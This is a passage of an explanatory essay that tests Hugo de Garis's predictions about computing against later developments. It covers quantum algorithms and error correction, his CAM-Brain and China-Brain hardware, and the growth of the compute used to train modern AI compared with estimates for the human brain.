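De Garis thought three-dimensional circuits would have to wait for reversible logic, but manufacturers have built them without it. Samsung began mass-producing stacked flash memory in 2013, and AI processors now sit beside stacks of about a dozen DRAM chips. IBM has begun stacking the transistors themselves. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) describes an IBM chip the size of a fingernail with almost 100 billion transistors, at nearly twice the density of the company's 2021 design.

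Stacked memory works because most of its cells are idle at any moment and idle cells give off very little heat. Processor logic is busy much more of the time, so de Garis had a point about heat there. A modern AI processor gives off roughly 100 watts per square centimetre. Ten thousand such layers, each a micrometre thick, would make a one-centimetre cube giving off a million watts. Heat therefore limits how many busy layers engineers can stack, but it hasn't stopped them from building stacked chips.

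### What 2^N means

A register of N ordinary bits holds one of 2^N possible strings. Describing N qubits takes a number, called an amplitude, for each of those strings, and a single operation can change all the amplitudes at once. De Garis concluded that a quantum computer needs "only one test" where an ordinary computer has to test every case in turn.

Measuring N qubits gives at most N bits. If a quantum computer tests all 2^N cases at once and the user simply measures the result, the user gets one case chosen at random, which a classical computer could also provide. A useful quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up before the measurement.

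For a search with no clues, this helps only a little. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum algorithm that takes roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of cases. With 100 qubits there are about 10^30 cases, so it takes nearly 10^15 steps. Aaronson, in *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, credits Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani with the proof that Grover's algorithm is optimal. They published it in 1997, four years before de Garis wrote that one test was enough. His asteroid of 10^40 qubits would need about 2^(5 × 10^39) steps to search all its cases.

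Some problems have a structure that makes cancellation much more effective. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring large numbers uses a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, it can use the remainders left when powers of 7 are divided by 15. They go 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the pattern has length 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7^2 is 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find this way. A quantum computer can work with a huge range of powers at once and make their amplitudes cancel except where they reveal the pattern's length.

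### The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured in 2009 that quantum computers cannot get exponential speed-ups on yes-or-no questions about random inputs, which almost never contain a pattern to exploit. In November 2026, an AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof, and the proof-checking program Lean verified it.

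PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the theorem by counting "looks" at a long string of bits. An ordinary computer reads one bit per look, while a quantum computer can spread a look over many positions. After T looks, the probability that the quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. The new proof shows that unless this polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit has a sizeable influence on its value. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, work out what remains of the polynomial, and repeat until the unread bits hardly affect the result. This gives a good estimate of the quantum computer's answer for all but a small fraction of strings, and the number of looks needed grows only as a fixed power of T.

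The theorem is narrower than some reactions to it suggest. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says it rules out a kind of speed-up that most experts didn't believe in anyway. It doesn't affect the quantum speed-ups for factoring or for simulating physics and chemistry. It also covers only yes-or-no questions. In 2022 Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found an exponential quantum advantage on random inputs for a search problem, where the computer has to produce a solution. The theorem is about how many times an algorithm looks at its input, so it doesn't directly limit total computing time.

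The 1997 result had already shown that de Garis's claim was wrong. The new theorem adds that, for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer can manage with exponentially fewer queries to the input only on rare inputs. A quantum artilect might be extraordinarily good at chemistry, but the theory doesn't imply that it would be 2^N times better at thinking in general.

### From 7 qubits to 70

In 2001 de Garis reported that the best quantum computers handled about seven qubits. IBM and Atom Computing both passed 1,000 in 2023, so the count doubled roughly every three years. At that pace, reaching 10^40 qubits would take more than 350 years.

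These are physical qubits, which make frequent errors. For long calculations, engineers combine many of them into one logical qubit so that errors can be found and corrected. Extra qubits check whether neighbouring qubits still match, without reading the information they hold. Naru News' *What is a logical qubit* explains that larger groups make fewer errors only if the physical qubits are accurate enough. In 2024 Google built one logical qubit from 101 physical ones. In October 2026 Quantinuum announced a group of 73 that failed about once in 200,000 rounds of checks, though it only stored information and did no calculation. *A new record in quantum error correction* (Hughes, 2026) reports that this failure rate is a record low.

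Experiments that do calculate use more logical qubits but protect them less. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) describes a trial by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase with 12 logical qubits on 97 physical ones. The researchers say they did not establish fault tolerance for the whole calculation. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, notes that its code detects errors without correcting them. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports the largest of these calculations, which used 70 error-corrected qubits and which no supercomputer could check in a reasonable time.

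The number of usable qubits has grown from 7 noisy ones to about 70 better ones. De Garis was right in 2001 that error correction would make larger machines possible. But error correction also undermines his picture of a heatless quantum artilect, because the machine has to keep resetting the qubits that check for errors, and each reset erases information, which generates heat.

### Topological qubits

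In 2008, de Garis expected topological quantum computers "soon". They would store each qubit's information in the joint state of two separate places, so that noise at one place could not change it.

Microsoft has pursued the idea for about two decades, looking for the right states at the ends of tiny superconducting wires. In 2021 a Microsoft-backed group at Delft retracted a 2018 *Nature* paper that had reported strong evidence for those states. Microsoft announced its Majorana 1 chip in February 2025 and Majorana 2 in June 2026. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*, reports the company's claim that the new qubits hold their state for an average of 20 seconds, compared with milliseconds for conventional chips.

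Many physicists doubt that these are topological qubits. Howlett (2026), in *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*, describes a series of bold claims followed by little evidence. Later that month, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Henry Legg of the University of St Andrews. He argues that Microsoft's claimed breakthrough rests on faulty foundations, according to *《自然》刊載物理學家新論文，質疑微軟的量子運算主張* (TechNews, 2026). *Ученые высказали новые сомнения в квантовом прорыве Microsoft* (Открытые системы, 2026) says the critique concerns the software Microsoft uses to search its measurements for signs of the topological state. If that software can mistake an ordinary device for a topological one, a long-lived qubit does not prove that the device is topological, since other effects could also make a qubit last.

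Microsoft is aiming for a scalable machine by 2029, 21 years after de Garis wrote "soon". Topology has helped quantum computing in another way, through the surface code used in Google's 101-qubit logical qubit. The code spreads one qubit's information over a grid of ordinary superconducting qubits so that a few local errors cannot destroy it. It grew out of the same theoretical work by Alexei Kitaev that inspired Microsoft's programme, but it needs no new state of matter.

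## The computing power that trained modern AI

De Garis also built hardware from the chips of his day. In 1993, when most researchers in his field worked with tens or hundreds of artificial neurons, he announced that he would build a brain with a billion of them by 2001. He recalls in the book draft that people laughed at him.

### The CAM-Brain Machine

An artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives and sends one on if the total passes a threshold. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes networks in which each signal is a single bit. Each network grows inside a block of 24 × 24 × 24 cells on reprogrammable chips. Some cells start as neurons and the rest start blank. The neurons send out growth signals that turn blank neighbours into branches, and six bits in each cell determine whether a branch there goes straight, turns,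 splits or stops. The machine's genetic algorithm repeatedly scores the networks and copies the best with small changes to those six bits.

Evolving one of these networks, or modules, could take 60,000 trials of up to 1,000 steps each. With 13,824 cells in a block, that comes to 829 billion cell updates. An earlier machine from MIT took up to 69 minutes to do this many. The CAM-Brain Machine, which cost $500,000, made 130 billion updates a second and cut the time to about six seconds. That was a real achievement for such a small team. But if each update counts as one bit flip, the machine was still about 77,000 times slower than the brain, by de Garis's figure.

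The machine could hold up to 75 million neurons. Each module had room for 1,152, one for every 12 cells, and the memory held about 64,000 modules. De Garis called the shortfall from a billion neurons "only one order of magnitude off", but he had no working brain of any size to show. Someone had to choose a task for each module and then connect the modules by hand. At one hour per module, a single engineer would have needed over 30 years for the whole job.

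With its memory full, the machine would also have run too slowly to control a robot. De Garis and his co-authors estimated that robot control required each module to update 500 to 2,000 times a second. At 130 billion cell updates a second, the machine could update each of 64,000 modules only about 147 times a second.

In 2001 de Garis's team in Brussels was still evolving single modules, such as one that detected whether a line was moving up or down, and it didn't get much further. According to de Garis's own account, reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002), switching the machine on often cut the power to the old building of his laboratory, Starlab. The machine worked after a move to a new building, but Starlab had not paid the full price, and the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. De Garis had seen his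 machine run for about a month, and a year later he guessed that the other machines were "probably gathering dust".

### The successor and the China-Brain Project

De Garis had expected to replace the machine anyway. In 2001 he reported a colleague's estimate that a few million dollars would buy a successor about 1,000 times better within about four years, and he promised in his essay that the next brain would have a billion neurons in that time. By the summer of 2002 he was still looking for the money. His group had meanwhile turned to quantum algorithms that were supposed to test all 2^N possible networks at once, but a measurement would reveal little about the results.

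Nobody seems to have paid for the thousandfold successor, judging by the hardware of de Garis's next large project. De Garis, Zhou and colleagues describe three boards of reprogrammable chips and a cluster of 10 to 20 PCs at Xiamen University in *The China-Brain Project*. The project had 10.5 million yuan, about 20 people and four years, from 2008 to 2011. The team planned to evolve 10,000 to 50,000 modules and use them to control a small walking robot, so that a casual observer would feel it had a brain.

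After six months the team had modules that recognized faces, shoes and mobile phones. For the face test, they photographed six people from five angles each, and a module trained on three pictures of one person also responded to the others. A shoe detector rejected faces about 95 per cent of the time. The tests were small and the results modest. The team used the manufacturer's software for the robot's movements.

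Then the group moved to graphics processors, the same kind of chip that would soon train modern AI. In *CuParcone A High-Performance Evolvable Neural Network Model*, Chen, Gao and de Garis (2010) report that their genetic algorithm ran 323 times faster on Nvidia hardware than on an ordinary single-processor server, with the same accuracy at telling men's faces from women's. But in *The China Brain Project*, de Garis, Chen and Goertzel (2011) still describe the complete brain in the future tense. De Garis had retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end, and Danaylov reports that he took up pure mathematics and mathematical physics.

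### Millions or billions of neurons

An older forecast did much better. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, written in May 1989, de Garis (1990) expected brain-like computers with "millions if not billions of artificial neurons" within one to two human generations, which he put at 20 to 50 years, or between 2009 and 2039.

IBM researchers simulated a billion neurons in 2009, on a supercomputer that ran at least 100 times slower than a brain. Popular Science (2013) reported a simulation of 530 billion neurons, several times the number in a human brain, that ran 1,500 times slower than real time. It also described Neurogrid, which ran a million neurons at the speed of a live brain on 5 watts. In 2024 Intel built Hala Point, a research computer whose specialized chips hold 1.15 billion neurons. De Garis was therefore right about the number of neurons, which was reached near the early end of his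 range. He also expected such machines to help scientists discover how the brain works, but progress there has been much slower.

The large language models behind today's chatbots are less clear evidence for this forecast, because people usually give their size in parameters, not neurons. Most parameters are weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, so they correspond to synapses. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters but only about 4.7 million conventional neurons, with 49,152 in each of its 96 layers. That is fewer neurons than the CAM-Brain Machine had room for.

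### Gradient descent on graphics processors

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network now known as AlexNet. It had about 650,000 neurons, less than a hundredth of the CAM-Brain Machine's capacity. They trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games.

The main difference was the training method. A genetic algorithm tests a whole network and gets back one score, which gives no indication of which weights to change. AlexNet's authors used gradient descent. Starting from the error in the network's output, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the layers and calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces it:

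new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error ÷ change in weight)

For a network with a million weights, finding the slopes by changing one weight at a time would take a million tests. Backpropagation finds them all with about as much computation as two extra runs of the network. The CAM-Brain Machine could not easily have switched to this method, because a neuron that outputs only 0 or 1 has no slope to follow except at its threshold.

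Gradient descent also suits graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. A network's weighted sums are mostly independent, so the work divides well among many circuits. This mattered more once clock speeds stopped rising.

The method also makes it easy to estimate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. For each word or part of a word, the network needs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and four more to work backwards from its error. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion words and parts of words, which gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

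### Why training compute outgrew Moore's law

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, found that the compute used to train the largest models grew by a factor of four to five each year between 2010 and 2024. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that compute for frontier language models grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. Under Moore's law, a doubling every two years, the annual growth factor is 1.4.

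Training AlexNet in 2012 took about 5 × 10^17 operations. The largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a figure, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is about a billion times as many in 13 years, while Moore's law would have given a factor of about 90.

The rest came mainly from using more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about 40 per cent of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the number of chips. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs, which leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips. If compute grows fourfold a year, those shares correspond to about 1.7 times as many chips, runs 1.6 times as long and chips 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast each year.

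Some of the gain in chip speed came from lower numerical precision rather than smaller transistors. Neural networks tolerate rounding, so developers moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit ones. Shorter numbers take less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are much smaller, because a multiplier's size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, performs about 67 trillion operations a second with 32-bit numbers, about 1,000 trillion with 16-bit numbers, and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Part of the gap between the 32-bit and 16-bit speeds comes from special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, which don't handle full 32-bit numbers.

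Money and electricity made the larger clusters possible, and neither appears in de Garis's hardware calculation. In his 2001 essay, he predicted that the market for brain-based computers would be worth "hundreds of trillions of dollars a year" within 10 to 20 years, which is more than the whole world economy produces. But he treated spending as a result of progress in hardware, when it was also a cause. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Epoch AI has found that the power needed for such runs roughly doubles every year.

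These sources of growth are easier to exhaust than de Garis's trend would have been if shrinking had continued. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed once training runs passed about 10^22 operations and needed large dedicated clusters. Runs can't keep getting longer either, because beyond about nine months a developer does better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they take up a growing share of the world's chips, even after allowing for their greater length.

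### One training run in brain-years

A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 320 years at 10^16 operations per second, de Garis's figure for the human brain. The handheld machine he described, running at 10^40 operations per second, would finish it in 10^-14 seconds.

Those times treat a bit flip as equal to an arithmetic operation, but multiplying two 16-bit numbers and adding the result to a total takes around a thousand bit flips in a chip's logic gates. The handheld machine would therefore need about 10^-11 seconds. The brain's time shouldn't grow similarly, because a signal that crosses a synapse is already weighted by the synapse's strength, which is roughly what one multiplication and addition does in an artificial network. De Garis's choice of unit thus overstates his machine's advantage over the brain by a factor of about a thousand, and correcting for this would cut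 it from 10^24 to 10^21.

De Garis's estimate of the brain's computing power has held up well. One method in Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a review for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 signals a second, well below de Garis's maximum of 10, and allows 1 to 100 operations for each signal. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and that a need for more than 10^21 is unlikely. The range of uncertainty is wide, and de Garis's 10^16 is well within it.

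| Hardware | Operations a second | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brain, Carlsmith's central figure | 10^15 | about 3,200 years |
| Brain, de Garis's figure | 10^16 | about 320 years |
| 100,000 H100 chips at 40 per cent of full speed | 4 × 10^19 | about a month |
| Handheld machine, 1,000 flips per operation | 10^37 | 10^-11 seconds |

With cooling and other equipment, that many H100s draw about 140 million watts and use nearly 100 gigawatt-hours over the month. A 20-watt brain working for 320 years would use about 1/1,700 as much energy. The industry thus passed the brain in speed by using huge numbers of chips, but its hardware remained far less energy-efficient.

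### From computing power to intelligence

In 2008 de Garis wrote that the top supercomputers were close to the brain's processing rate but still "far from being intelligent by human standards". Measured in bit flips per second, the unit he used, they had already passed that rate, since the fastest performed nearly 5 × 10^14 arithmetic operations a second and each operation flips many bits. His point still holds, because raw speed had clearly not been enough to give them human-level intelligence.

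De Garis expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. He thought molecule-sized robots would explore the brain's circuits, scientists would work out an "intelligence theory", and engineers would copy the results. A profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, *Hugo de Garis*, quotes him as saying that "real AI" would have to wait for brain scanning and molecular-scale circuits, because "our present tools are too primitive."

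Modern AI needed neither. Artificial neurons began as a rough sketch of biological ones, but language models get their abilities from gradient descent on huge amounts of text, and nobody had to understand the brain first. De Garis's own engineering was closer to this approach than his theory was. He argued that brain-like systems would be too complicated to design, so an automatic search would have to find the circuits. Modern training does this search for the whole network at once, so nobody has to choose and connect thousands of modules by hand.

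Better methods have also reduced the hardware needed. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would have taken 3.6 × 10^27 with the methods of two years ago. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier with less than a fifth of the compute listed for Grok 4.

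Kaplan can see figures that outsiders have to guess, and he says public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have usually been too high. The fivefold growth rate in recent years depends partly on such estimates, so it warrants some caution. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding better algorithms takes many experiments. De Garis's view that computing power is a prerequisite therefore still stands, but the amount required keeps falling.

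In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. Kaplan's figures don't cover OpenAI, but the exact number hardly affects the comparison with de Garis's forecast. If training had taken a hundred times as many operations as Grok 4's training, the handheld machine could have done them all in about five nanoseconds.

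This makes de Garis too pessimistic about the hardware needed for useful machine intelligence. His larger claim, that trillions of trillions of times more computing power could mean a mind greater by the same factor, has much weaker support. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of about −0.05. If that held far beyond the tested range, 10^24 times more compute would reduce the error by a factor of about 16. Prediction error is a poor measure of intelligence, and a small reduction can bring large new abilities. But the result gives no reason to expect intelligence to grow in proportion to the number of bit flips.
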